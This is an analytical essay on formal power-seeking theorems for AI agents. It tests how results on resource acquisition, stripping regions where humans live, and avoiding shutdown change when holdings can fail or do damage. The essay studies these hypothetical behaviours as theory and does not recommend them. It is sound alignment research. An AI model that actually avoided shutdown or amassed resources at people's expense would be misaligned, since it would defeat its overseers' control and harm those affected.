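The induction fails if items can damage one another. Suppose the original plan needs a glass lens on step 10, and the lunch yields a flask of acid on step 1. At each step there is a 1 percent chance that the flask leaks and destroys both itself and the lens. The lens then has only about a 90 percent chance of surviving ten steps, whereas an agent without the lunch would still have it. The lunch therefore makes the original plan less likely to succeed, even if the agent never uses the acid.

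A similar difficulty arises in the mathematics of randomly moving particles. If two particles merge into one when they meet, a system that starts with more particles still has at least as many later as one that starts with fewer. According to *Systems of branching, annihilating, and coalescing particles* (2012), if the particles instead destroy each other, the system is no longer monotone and many simple comparison arguments can't be used.

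Theorem 1 is fragile for the same reason. It depends on a tie between taking the lunch and leaving it, and any expected damage breaks the tie. Unless the new resources are useful enough to make up for the damage, the agent should leave them.

In *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, Neyer (2022) criticized the model for assuming that resources don't decay. Neyer thought that decay alone would at most slow an agent's growth, and the repaired lemma supports this for items that fail independently. Neyer mainly argued that decay matters in combination with other things the model leaves out, such as ignorance and the agent's dependence on its own parts. A probe with a broken sensor might lead the agent to plan on extracting gas from an empty hole. More resources also mean more to monitor and maintain. But the acid would harm even an agent that knew all the probabilities, and so would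 a resource whose upkeep outweighed its value.

Neyer concluded that a highly capable AI might treat other agents gently, because it could depend on them for repairs. In the comments, Richard Ngo replied that such an AI could probably solve most of these problems, and suggested asking which inventions it would need before breakdowns stopped being a serious risk. Donald Hobson imagined a mature AI with so much redundancy and self-repair that its chance of breaking down was around $10^{-40}$, which would make decay irrelevant. He gave no calculation for this estimate.

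### How much damage Theorems 2 and 3 can tolerate

Theorem 2 is much sturdier than Theorem 1 because it rests on a strict gap between $U(b)$ and $u$. Let $d$ be the utility the agent expects to lose because the extra resources fail, including both the damage they do and any part of the plan it can no longer carry out. Combining this with Theorem 3 gives the condition

$$U(b) - u > \Delta u_i + d.$$

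If the plan gains 10 units of utility and the agent's concern for region $i$ is worth at most 3, the agent will still take something from the region as long as the expected loss from damage is below 7. The theorem already allowed the agent a bounded concern for the region, and expected damage enters the inequality in the same way.

The definition of $u$ needs a small change, however. A null action can destroy resources, since it only has to return nothing new. In the original model, the agent never gains by dumping resources in region $i$, because an unwanted resource is harmless where it is. The proof can therefore assume that the agent can leave idle whatever it would have allocated to region $i$. But an agent that starts with a leaking drum of chemicals might do better by dumping it in region $i$, so a strategy with only null actions there could beat $u$. Redefining $u$ as the most utility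 the agent can expect from the other regions under any strategy that takes only null actions in region $i$ fixes the proof.

The repair reveals a reason to interfere that the original model leaves out. An agent with dangerous holdings may have a use for a region that contains nothing it wants. All its actions there would be null, but they could still make the region uninhabitable.

Theorem 2 requires that whatever the plan needs at step $t+1$ be among the new resources that the lunch yields at step $t$. The agent can use each new resource as soon as it arrives, so the theorem supports taking resources but not stockpiling them.

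### The Bit Universe with dangerous energy

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their results with a toy model called the Bit Universe, which makes it easy to calculate the difference between stripping a region and stockpiling what it yields. Each region contains $m$ bits with values 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one bit per region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into X and releases one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse, at most once per region per step. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and weights each region by how much a 1 there is worth.

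Suppose the agent gives region $i$ a weight of zero and every other region a positive weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the other regions start with at least $m$ zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in region $i$, or all but one. If two bits were left in region $i$ and a 0 remained in another region, the agent could burn one of the two and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remained in the other regions, the agent must have burned some of their bits for fuel, and it would have done better to burn the bits left in region $i$ instead.

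Now make energy dangerous. While the agent holds a unit, it has a hazard rate of $h$ per step. If the unit fails, it disappears and turns valued 1s into X, with a total loss of $D$. Let a 1 in any of the valued regions be worth 1. If the agent burns a bit in region $i$, the energy is exposed to this risk for $s$ steps, and the agent then uses it to turn a valued 0 into a 1, its expected gain is

$$(1-h)^s - D\left[1 - (1-h)^s\right].$$

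The table gives this gain for a hazard rate of 1 percent. Energy that the agent uses on the step after burning has $s = 0$ if only leftover energy is dangerous, and $s = 1$ if energy is dangerous as soon as it is released.

| Damage $D$ | $s = 0$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 10$ | $s = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.27 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.79 | −1.01 | −12.31 |
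| 100 | 1 | −0.01 | −8.66 | −63.03 |

If only leftover energy is dangerous, the agent strips region $i$ no matter how high the hazard rate is, because it never needs to have any energy left over. If energy is dangerous as soon as it is released, burning a bit and using the energy immediately is worthwhile as long as $h < 1/(1+D)$. With no deadline, the agent can repeat this until region $i$ has no bits left. If $h$ is above that threshold, the agent leaves region $i$ alone.

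Stockpiling dangerous energy does much worse than using it immediately. Suppose each region has 100 bits, and 100 valued regions each contain a single 0. The agent can burn one bit of region $i$ per step and use each unit of energy on the next step, or it can burn all 100 bits first and then use all the energy at once. If the energy is safe, both plans gain exactly 100. If it is dangerous from its release, with $h = 0.01$ and $D = 1$, immediate use gains 98 on average and stockpiling about 25.5. With $D = 20$, immediate use still gains 79 on average, while stockpiling loses about 682. Both plans strip region $i$ completely, so its inhabitants would fare equally badly under either.

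In the original model, only the final state counts, so the agent doesn't care when it uses a unit of energy and has no reason to prefer a stockpile, even when energy is perfectly safe. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates the model with utility added up over every step, so that immediate use would be better even without any danger.

An agent needs a stockpile if some action requires many resources at once, as launching a spacecraft might. If an action needs ten units and the agent gathers one per step, the first unit is exposed for ten steps. At a hazard rate of 1 percent, the agent should expect about 0.53 failures among the ten units, compared with 0.1 if it could use each one immediately. It can reduce this to 0.1 by burning a bit in each of ten regions on the same step. Unburned bits never decay in this model, so the regions are a safer store than the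 agent's own stock. Dangerous energy therefore gives the agent a reason to leave regions untouched for longer, and then to take from many of them at once.

Dangerous energy also changes what an agent does with a surplus. If the valued regions contain only 60 zeros, an agent with safe energy needs to burn only 60 of the 100 bits in region $i$. It could also burn the other 40 without doing any worse, which is the kind of tie that Theorem 1 describes. If the hazard rate is 1 percent, $D = 1$, and energy is dangerous as soon as it is released, the agent burns about 61 bits on average, to allow for failures, and leaves the rest because spare energy can only do damage.

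Frank Tipler has suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this argument requires showing not just that there is more energy elsewhere, but that stripping Earth would use more resources than it yields. They think this is implausible, because an average square metre of land holds around $10^8$ joules of chemical energy in living matter. If surplus energy is dangerous to hold, abundance elsewhere is a stronger reason to leave Earth alone, since an agent with enough energy for all its uses is better off without more. But this protects Earth only from an agent with limited uses for energy.

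Benson-Tilsen and Soares also show that caring about a region does not protect it from interference. If energy is safe, an optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 in any region $i$ with positive weight $w$, because the agent can always burn one 0 to turn another into a 1. If energy is dangerous from the moment it is released, that exchange is worthwhile only if $w(1-h) > hD$. With a hazard rate of 1 percent and $D = 20$, the agent has no reason to make the exchange in a region with a weight below about 0.2.

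Thorstad objects that the agent's designer chooses the weights. A designer could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it from elsewhere. If stored energy could damage the human region, a larger weight there also raises $D$, which makes energy gathered from any region less worthwhile to hold.

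## Theorems that count options in Markov decision processes

Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave their agent a separate stock of resources, so their equations show explicitly what can happen to those resources. The best-known theorems about power-seeking, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), have no such stock. They use Markov decision processes, where the agent is always in one of finitely many states, and owning something just means being in one state rather than another. For example, "forty litres of petrol in the cellar" is one state and "empty cellar" is another, and the mathematics doesn't mark the first as richer. The theorems compare states by what the agent can still do from each of them, so any assumption about how the agent's possessions can fail has to enter through that comparison.

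### Options, POWER and "most" goals

An option, in these theorems, is a whole future rather than a single move. If an agent follows policy $\pi$ from state $s$, its visit distribution records how much discounted time it can expect to spend in each state:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}].$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's state at step $t$, and $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a vector with a 1 in that state's entry and 0 elsewhere. The policy's value is the sum of the visit distribution's entries, each multiplied by the reward for its state. The set $\mathcal{F}(s)$ contains every visit distribution available from $s$, and has only one element if the agent can never leave $s$.

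Turner and colleagues measure how well placed an agent is by averaging over goals. For reward functions $R$ drawn from some distribution, they define

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big],$$

where $V^*_R$ is the optimal value. They subtract $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. A position that leads to a choice of two permanent end states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two numbers. With three end states it is 3/4.

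These figures depend on the distribution. If the distribution contains only goals of being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore make claims about "most" reward functions. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all versions made by shuffling which state gets which reward. A claim is true for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour it as oppose it. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which a tied version counts for neither side.

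Their proofs all compare a set of options with a larger set that contains a copy of it. The larger set contains a copy if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. Whenever a reward function favours the smaller set, making the same swaps in the rewards produces one that favours the larger set. Different reward functions produce different swapped versions, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

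By Proposition 6.6, if $\mathcal{F}(s)$ contains a copy of $\mathcal{F}(s')$, $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for most distributions over reward functions. The copy only needs to include the options from $s'$ that are uniquely best for some reward function. By Proposition 6.9, if the futures that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow another, and the agent has no other way into the states concerned, the first action tends to lead to more POWER and tends to be optimal. Turner and colleagues suggest that, in a room with a vase, most goals make it best not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it would only remove options.

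Both propositions hold at any discount rate, but Turner and colleagues concede that the required symmetries are hard to satisfy. Two further results cover agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, so that only the long-run share of time spent in each state matters. By Theorem 6.13, if one set of long-run options contains a copy of another, and the two share no states with the agent's other worthwhile options, then the first set contains the agent's best option under at least as many reward functions as the second does. By Corollary 6.14, if an agent could settle permanently in either a given state or some other state, then most reward functions make it best to end up somewhere other than the given one. Shutdown is usually a state of this kind. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches one "game over" screen, while a player who dodges it can still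 reach thousands of long-run outcomes.

Resources do not appear in any of these results. In the discussion section, Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with little discounting will tend to seek power by accumulating resources at the expense of other agents. They also caution that "irregular stochasticity" in the environment can make the similarity requirement of Theorem 6.13 hard to meet, which matters a great deal for breakable resources.

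### An acquisition that can end in a wreck

A small example shows how much that caveat covers. The example and the calculations based on it are illustrations, not published results. An agent that maximizes average reward is offered a tank of fuel. If it declines, it can settle permanently in either of two nearby towns. If it accepts, it can instead settle permanently in any of three distant towns, but with probability $\varepsilon$ the tank explodes on the way and the agent stays in the wreck forever.

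If $\varepsilon = 0$, Theorem 6.13 applies. Swapping the labels of the two nearby towns with those of two distant ones turns the options after declining into options after acquiring. Acquiring still has one town left over, so it tends to be optimal.

If $\varepsilon$ is above zero, no relabelling works. Each option after declining is a list with a single 1, while each option after acquiring has two nonzero entries, $1-\varepsilon$ for a distant town and $\varepsilon$ for the wreck. Reordering a list cannot turn one kind into the other. The theorem's definitions allow chance events, but the probabilities have to match exactly.

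The conclusion fails along with the proof. A counterexample is the reward function that is 1 in every state except one, where it is 0. Its orbit consists of the different choices of the bad state. If the bad state is a town, the agent can settle in another town whether it declines or acquires, so the two choices are equally good. They are also equally good if the bad state is one the agent merely passes through. But if the bad state is the wreck, declining yields 1 and acquiring yields $1-\varepsilon$. Acquiring is therefore strictly worse for one reward function in the orbit and strictly better for none, even if $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion.

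The opposite claim, that declining is better for most reward functions, is also false. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 in a single end state and 0 everywhere else. Acquiring is better if that state is one of the three distant towns or the wreck, and declining is better if it is one of the two nearby towns, so acquiring is better for four of these six reward functions. Having more reachable end states helps an agent that wants a particular one, but an agent content with almost any of them has more to lose from the explosion.

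Averages are much less fragile than majorities within every orbit. With independent uniform rewards, the best reward the agent can expect averages 2/3 after declining and $0.75(1-\varepsilon) + 0.5\varepsilon$, or $0.75 - 0.25\varepsilon$, after acquiring. Acquiring therefore has the higher average until $\varepsilon$ reaches 1/3. The share of reward functions for which acquiring is better is about $0.6 - 0.45\varepsilon + 0.183\varepsilon^2$.

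| Risk of a wreck, $\varepsilon$ | Average best reward after acquiring (0.667 after declining) | Share of reward functions that favour acquiring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.700 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.675 | 48% |
| 0.4 | 0.650 | 45% |

Between about 0.25 and 0.33, acquiring gives the agent more POWER on average, yet is the better choice for fewer than half of the reward functions. Turner and colleagues found that the two measures can rank actions differently even without wrecks. In one of their examples, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the alternative to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of uniformly drawn reward functions.

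The threshold of 1/3 also favors acquiring, because it treats the wreck as a destination like any other. A random reward function is as likely to assign a high value to the wreck as to a town, so the explosion only removes the agent's choice of destination. If the wreck is worth 0 under every goal, the average after acquiring is $0.75(1-\varepsilon)$, and the agent should decline once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/9.

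In the theorem's defence, a small risk makes only a small difference. With rewards between 0 and 1, the risk of a wreck lowers the value of acquiring by at most $\varepsilon$, so any goal for which acquiring was better by more than $\varepsilon$ still favours it. Turner and colleagues list "almost similar" sets of options as a subject for future work. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (2024) studies the related question of whether an agent that heads straight for a safe state still does so after a slight change to its environment. The paper measures the size of the change with a bisimulation metric, which compares the structure and rewards of two decision processes. In one of its cases, a state splits into two and the transition probabilities shift a little, but going to the safe state as soon as possible remains optimal.

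This kind of continuity preserves preferences that were already strong, but not ties. An agent that is indifferent among several comfortable outcomes will turn down even a very small extra risk if its options are otherwise equal. The remaining conclusion applies to a large share of goals under some assumed distribution, which is weaker than applying to a majority in every orbit.

### When the loss is confined

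Now change what the explosion does. Suppose it destroys the tank and leaves the agent unharmed back where it would have been if it had declined, with the two nearby towns still within reach. Let $A$ be the highest reward in the distant towns and $M$ the highest in the nearby ones. Acquiring is then worth $(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon M$, and declining is worth $M$. The difference is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(A - M),$$

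which has the same sign at every risk short of certainty. Acquiring is better for exactly the goals that favoured it when the tank was perfectly safe, and with uniform rewards that remains 60 percent of them even if the tank explodes 99 times in 100. Theorem 6.13 still does not apply, since the lists still don't match, but here its conclusion is true anyway.

Suppose also that the tank adds to the agent's old options instead of replacing them, so the agent can settle in either of the nearby towns or in one distant town. Then acquiring the tank is at least as good as not acquiring it for every reward function, not just for most. By the imitation argument again, the agent can plan to settle in its favourite nearby town whatever happens to the tank. With uniform rewards, acquiring is strictly better a third of the time. But if a failure still leaves the agent in the wreck, keeping the old options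 is not enough, because an agent that only wants to be anywhere but the wreck is again better off without the tank.

Only the risk added by holding the resource causes trouble for the theorem. If declining the resource carries the same probability $\varepsilon$ of ending in the same wrecked state, every option on both sides has the entries $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and the original relabelling still works.

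### Why the result about shutdown is sturdier

Corollary 6.14 still holds when the tank can explode. Suppose the agent has a third choice at the start, a button that shuts it down permanently. If a reward function makes shutdown strictly the best outcome, swapping the rewards for shutdown and the first nearby town gives the town a higher reward than shutdown. The agent can reach that town with certainty, so shutdown is no longer best, regardless of what the tank does.

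The same swap with the second nearby town gives a different reward function that also disfavours shutdown. So at most a third of the versions in any orbit make shutdown strictly best, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

The argument requires at least one alternative to shutdown that the agent can reach with certainty and stay in forever, and a machine that wears out may not have one. Suppose a robot can either shut down or keep running, and must spend a tenth of its running time under repair. In the long run it is off, working or under repair. Let the reward be 1 in two of these states and 0 in the third. If being off has reward 0, running is better. If repair has reward 0, running averages 0.9 and being off averages 1. If working has reward 0, running averages only 0.1 and being off still averages 1. Shutdown is therefore better in two of the three cases. If the robot could also park and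 idle without wear, it would have the certain alternative that the corollary requires.

Permanent breakdowns are worse for the corollary than repairs. If the robot has a fixed chance of breaking for good in each period, it will eventually break with probability 1. An agent that maximizes average reward ignores any finite stretch of time, so it is effectively choosing between being off and being broken. Counting reward functions does not favor either outcome.

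### Decision-makers that do not optimize

The theorems so far concern agents that choose optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends them to many other ways of choosing, provided they are retargetable. A way of choosing is retargetable from a set of outcomes $A$ to a set $B$ if, whenever its settings make it more likely to pick from $A$ than from $B$, some shuffle of those settings makes it more likely to pick from $B$ than from $A$. By Theorem 3.6 of the paper, if $n$ different shuffles do this and never produce the same settings as each other, then every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many settings that favour $B$ as settings that favour $A$.

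"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" gives the example of Pac-Man choosing among three endings: a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. A utility function assigns 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in some order. An agent that maximizes utility dies under two of the six possible orders and survives under the other four. The same two-to-one ratio holds for an agent that minimizes utility, and for one that is more likely to pick better outcomes but doesn't always pick the best. An agent that always walks into the ghost, whatever its settings, is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

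For choices among lotteries, Turner and Tadepalli require $B$ to contain $n$ copies of $A$, and each relabelling must also leave the agent's whole menu of lotteries unchanged. The exploding tank fails this test for the same reason as before. It also fails the underlying condition that the agent can be retargeted, at least for an agent that optimizes. If the agent's goal is to be anywhere but the wreck, no shuffle of its rewards makes acquiring the tank strictly better.

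Agents that maximize expected utility less strictly are less sensitive to small losses. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.05, and again let the wreck have utility 0 and everything else utility 1. A satisficer that picks at random among all lotteries with expected utility of at least 0.9 accepts all five. Three of them involve the tank, so it acquires the tank 60 percent of the time. A Boltzmann-rational agent, which picks each lottery with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, acquires the tank about 59 percent of the time. If the wreck instead has utility −100, the satisficer never acquires the tank, and the Boltzmann-rational agent does so about 1 percent of the time.

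Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game about exploring a temple full of traps. Many more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that maximizes reward for the screen it sees at step 1,000 will leave the room under most reward functions. The game is deterministic, but they remark that in a game with chance events "the analysis would proceed similarly". That is true if the chances outside the room mirror those inside, but if leaving brings a risk that staying does not, the wreck problem arises.

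"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" adds that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, an early algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could send it elsewhere. The later Go-Explore can find its way around the level. This comparison concerns whether an agent can reach distant outcomes at all, but an agent that explores well also learns which of those outcomes are likely to kill it.

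### Trained agents that can break down

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study agents whose goals were shaped by training. They consider every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assume that the agent has learned one of these at random. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent may have learned to want the coin or to want the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation, where one action is certain to lead to shutdown and the agent cannot return to any state it saw in training.

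Their proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a recurrent state, a state to which the agent can keep returning with probability 1. They assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it would collect that reward for ever. If the agent can expect more than one discounted visit to the recurrent state, the swap turns a goal that leads the agent to shut down into one that leads it to avoid shutdown. With $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

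A machine with any chance of breaking permanently has no working states that are recurrent in this sense, so the theorem does not apply to it as stated. But the swap depends only on the visit count, which is easy to recalculate. If the agent goes straight to a working state and stays there until the machine breaks, the expected number of discounted visits equals the earlier table's value for a holding that yields 1 per period and does no damage when it fails. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 100 for a machine that never breaks and 33.6 for one with a 2 percent hazard rate, both far above 1. Breakage reduces the count more for distant states. Without it, a state still counts if reaching it takes up to 458 extra steps. With the same 2 percent risk along the way, the limit is 116. Breakage therefore reduces $n$, but as long as one suitable state remains nearby, at least half of the goals still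 favour avoiding shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem tolerates breakdowns better than Turner and colleagues' does, largely because it assumes that rewards are never negative. The worst a breakdown can then do is stop the rewards, which shutdown does as well. Suppose that a breakdown carries a penalty of 100 in addition to ending the agent's work, and that shutdown gives a reward of 1 and each visit to the working state gives 0.5. With the figures above, the expected penalty from breaking down is about 66.4, so continuing to work is worth about −49.7 and the agent shuts down. After the two rewards are swapped, working gives 1 per visit and is worth 33.6 − 66.4, or about −32.9, while shutdown gives 0.5. The agent still shuts down, so the proof fails. The assumption that rewards are never negative therefore rules out failures that leave the agent worse off than if it had been switched off.

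### From keeping options to amassing resources

Thorstad objects that people cite all three of these papers as showing that agents will pursue power, when the papers show only that agents will tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. He considers two ways to get from Turner and colleagues' theorems to their conjecture about resources. First, an agent that values its options might take resources to gain more options and to stop humans from closing any off. Thorstad answers that disempowering humans may itself close options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with, a point he takes from Gallow, and that an agent can value options without being willing to cause a catastrophe for them. Second, one might say that keeping options open is power-seeking by definition. But POWER is only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want more of it in order to save whales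 or drink green tea.

He also doubts that counting options measures anything an agent would care about. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, and in which it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything outside it, and the theorems imply that most reward functions will favour going in. Either that is right, and the threat is easy to remove, or a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, and the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour in general. The same objection applies to the tank example. If we painted half the houses in one of the nearby towns and counted the result as two towns, declining would offer as many options as acquiring.

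A third objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and it is no accident that he has this preference instead of the reverse. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by counting only goals that fit the agent's training. But they still treat every assignment of the remaining rewards to unfamiliar states as equally likely, and Thorstad argues that good training would make some of those assignments much less likely than others.

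The best reply to the first objection is that the theorem from Turner and colleagues applies directly to acquiring resources. It covers forks where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run options, one of which contains a copy of the other. At such a fork, the action with the larger set tends both to be optimal and to bring more POWER. A resource that opens up more end states creates this kind of fork. Turner reads the results this way in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He describes instrumental convergence as the claim that gaining power and resources is the best way to achieve most objectives, and says he proves it under reasonably broad conditions.

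The reply seems right for resources that cannot fail. It also works for resources whose failure leaves the agent no worse off than if it had declined them, though that result needs a separate proof. If a resource can seriously harm the agent, the choice between acquiring and declining it lacks the required symmetry, and whether acquiring it is better depends on the likelihood of harm, its severity and the agent's goal.

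The reply also leaves open how much an agent would acquire, and Thorstad's argument about catastrophe depends on that amount. Tarsney, whose theorem uses a different model, expects such results to predict behaviour best where near-absolute power is within reach. In Turner and colleagues' framework, POWER cannot exceed the average over goals of the highest reward in any state. An agent reaches this maximum if it can move to any state in one step with certainty and stay there, and further resources then do not increase its POWER.

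Each additional end state raises the average toward that ceiling by a smaller amount, so it justifies less risk. With independent uniform rewards, going from two end states to three raises the agent's average best reward from 0.667 to 0.75, which justifies up to a one-in-three chance of a wreck. Going from 99 end states to 100 raises it by about 0.0001, which justifies a chance of no more than about one in 5,000.

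## Theorems about choices in decision trees

The theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares and of Turner and colleagues assume worlds with regions to harvest or rewards that add up over time. Tarsney wanted a result that did not depend on such details. His agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram in which some nodes are choices, some are chance events, and every path ends in an outcome. The agent's utility depends only on that outcome.

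A tree can easily include a tank that explodes, since an explosion is just another chance event. The theorems themselves therefore don't assume that holdings are safe. They say that agents with random goals tend to choose positions that give them more power, in several precise senses of "more". Whether having a resource puts an agent in such a position is a separate question, and the answer depends on what happens when the resource fails. (The worked examples in this section are illustrations, not published results.)

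### Random goals and sets of lotteries

A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice in the tree, and may include random choices. Each strategy produces a lottery over final outcomes, so each position in the tree offers a set of lotteries. An agent choosing between two positions compares the best lottery in one set with the best in the other.

With three outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle. The corners are the lotteries that make one outcome certain, and the centre gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. The lotteries available from a position form a region of the triangle. This region has no dents or holes, because the agent can randomize between any two strategies.

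Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a random utility function that meets three conditions. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities shuffled among the outcomes. No range of utility functions has zero probability. And the agent almost certainly doesn't value every outcome equally. If two positions are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

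A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each definition requires this to be true for every distribution of goals that meets the three conditions.

### Inclusion, and losing a certainty

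Under Tarsney's first definition of power, inclusion, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. By his Proposition 1, this ranking is strictly convergent. An agent can never do worse with the larger set, since the best lottery in the smaller set is still available. For any added lottery, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set, and so do all utility functions close enough to that one. Together, these utility functions have positive probability, so the agent has a positive probability of doing strictly better with the larger set.

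If a holding has confined loss and keeping it doesn't require giving up anything else, it satisfies inclusion. By the imitation argument, every lottery available without the holding is still available with it.

A spreading loss can break inclusion by making a certain outcome uncertain. Suppose a robot can moor its barge on the north shore or the south shore, and a motor would also let it reach an island. The motor can't be removed once fitted, and with probability $h$ it jams and strands the barge on the island. If $h$ is zero, the motor only adds an option, but if $h$ is above zero, the robot can no longer be certain of ending up on the shore it chooses.

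This small change reverses what most agents do, assuming that no two outcomes are exactly tied in value. If the motor never jams, a robot that likes the island best will fit it, and a robot that prefers a shore is indifferent. A random robot therefore fits the motor with probability 1/3 + 1/3, or 2/3. If the motor can jam, every robot that prefers a shore refuses it, and the probability drops to 1/3, whether the motor jams once in ten trips or once in a billion.

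### Interiority, and how much hazard it can absorb

Tarsney's second definition, interiority, is more demanding. Every lottery in the old set must lie strictly inside the new set, so that the agent can adjust it slightly in every direction and stay within the new set. This ranking is absolutely convergent (Proposition 2). Unless the agent values all outcomes equally, it can improve its best old lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and the result is still in the new set.

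A lottery in the interior of the set of available lotteries has some margin around it, so it can stay in the interior when a small hazard changes the set. Suppose an agent that declines a resource gets each of three outcomes with probability 1/3, while an agent that takes it can choose any lottery that gives each outcome a probability of at least 0.1. Suppose also that, with probability $h$, the resource fails and the third outcome happens regardless of which lottery the agent chose.

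The failure makes the third outcome harder to avoid. The lowest probability the agent can now give it is

$$0.1(1-h) + h = 0.1 + 0.9h.$$

The old lottery stays strictly inside the new set as long as the lowest probability the agent can give the third outcome is below 1/3, which requires $h < 7/27$, or about 0.26. The other two outcomes put no limit on $h$, because the agent can still make either one as unlikely as before. Below 7/27, every agent that cares about anything takes the resource, including agents whose only goal is to avoid the third outcome. Those agents are the first to refuse it when $h$ rises above 7/27.

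The same reasoning gives a bound for other cases. Suppose that every lottery within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each old one is available from the new position, and that a failure always leads to the same outcome. Then the old lotteries stay inside the new set whenever

$$h < \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \sqrt{2}}.$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is the greatest possible distance between two lotteries, so a single threshold works for every goal. This threshold may be stricter than necessary. In the example, it is about 0.17, while the true limit is 0.26.

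Here $h$ is the probability of failure over the whole time the agent holds the resource. At a hazard rate of 2 percent per period, the probability of at least one failure passes 7/27 in the fifteenth period, so the agent stays within the margin only if it uses the resource before then.

A margin is also impossible if the old position could already guarantee some outcome. A lottery that makes one outcome certain is a corner of the triangle, and a corner cannot lie strictly inside any set of lotteries. The robot on the barge could already guarantee either shore, so no motor could give it more power in this second sense.

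### Beyond the threshold

Once $h$ exceeds 7/27, the theorem no longer covers the three-outcome example, and the result depends on how goals are distributed. Tarsney distinguishes between agents that are easy to please and agents that are hard to please. Easy-to-please agents find most outcomes close to ideal and mainly want protection from a few bad ones, while hard-to-please agents find most outcomes nearly worthless and want the power to bring about a few good ones. He uses this distinction to prove that no complete ranking of positions can be convergent (Proposition 5).

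The table shows the share of agents that take the resource. "Easy to please" means that two of the three outcomes are worth 1 and the other is worth 0, while "hard to please" means that one is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0.

| Probability of failure $h$ | Independent uniform utilities | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 67% | 100% |
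| 0.5 | 75% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 59% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 67% | 33% |

Up to $h = 7/12$, or about 0.58, at least two thirds of agents take the resource under any distribution that treats the outcomes alike. A majority can therefore still take it when $h$ is well above the point where some agents start to refuse. Above 7/12, hard-to-please agents mostly refuse because the resource is too unreliable to get them what they want.

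In these figures, a failure is an outcome like any other, as the wreck was in the fuel-tank example. If every goal ranked the third outcome last, and the middle outcome's utility were uniformly distributed between those of the other two, the share taking the resource would be 86 percent at $h = 0.3$, 24 percent at $h = 0.5$, and zero for $h \geq 7/12$.

### Running risks to gain power

Tarsney also uses Proposition 2 to show that agents will take risks to gain power. He imagines an agent that can keep its present position or gamble. With probability $p$ the gamble leads to an outcome the agent dislikes, and otherwise it leads to a position with more power. If the new position is better in the sense of interiority, every agent that cares about anything will gamble when $p$ is small enough. If it is better only in the sense of inclusion, some agents will gamble and others won't.

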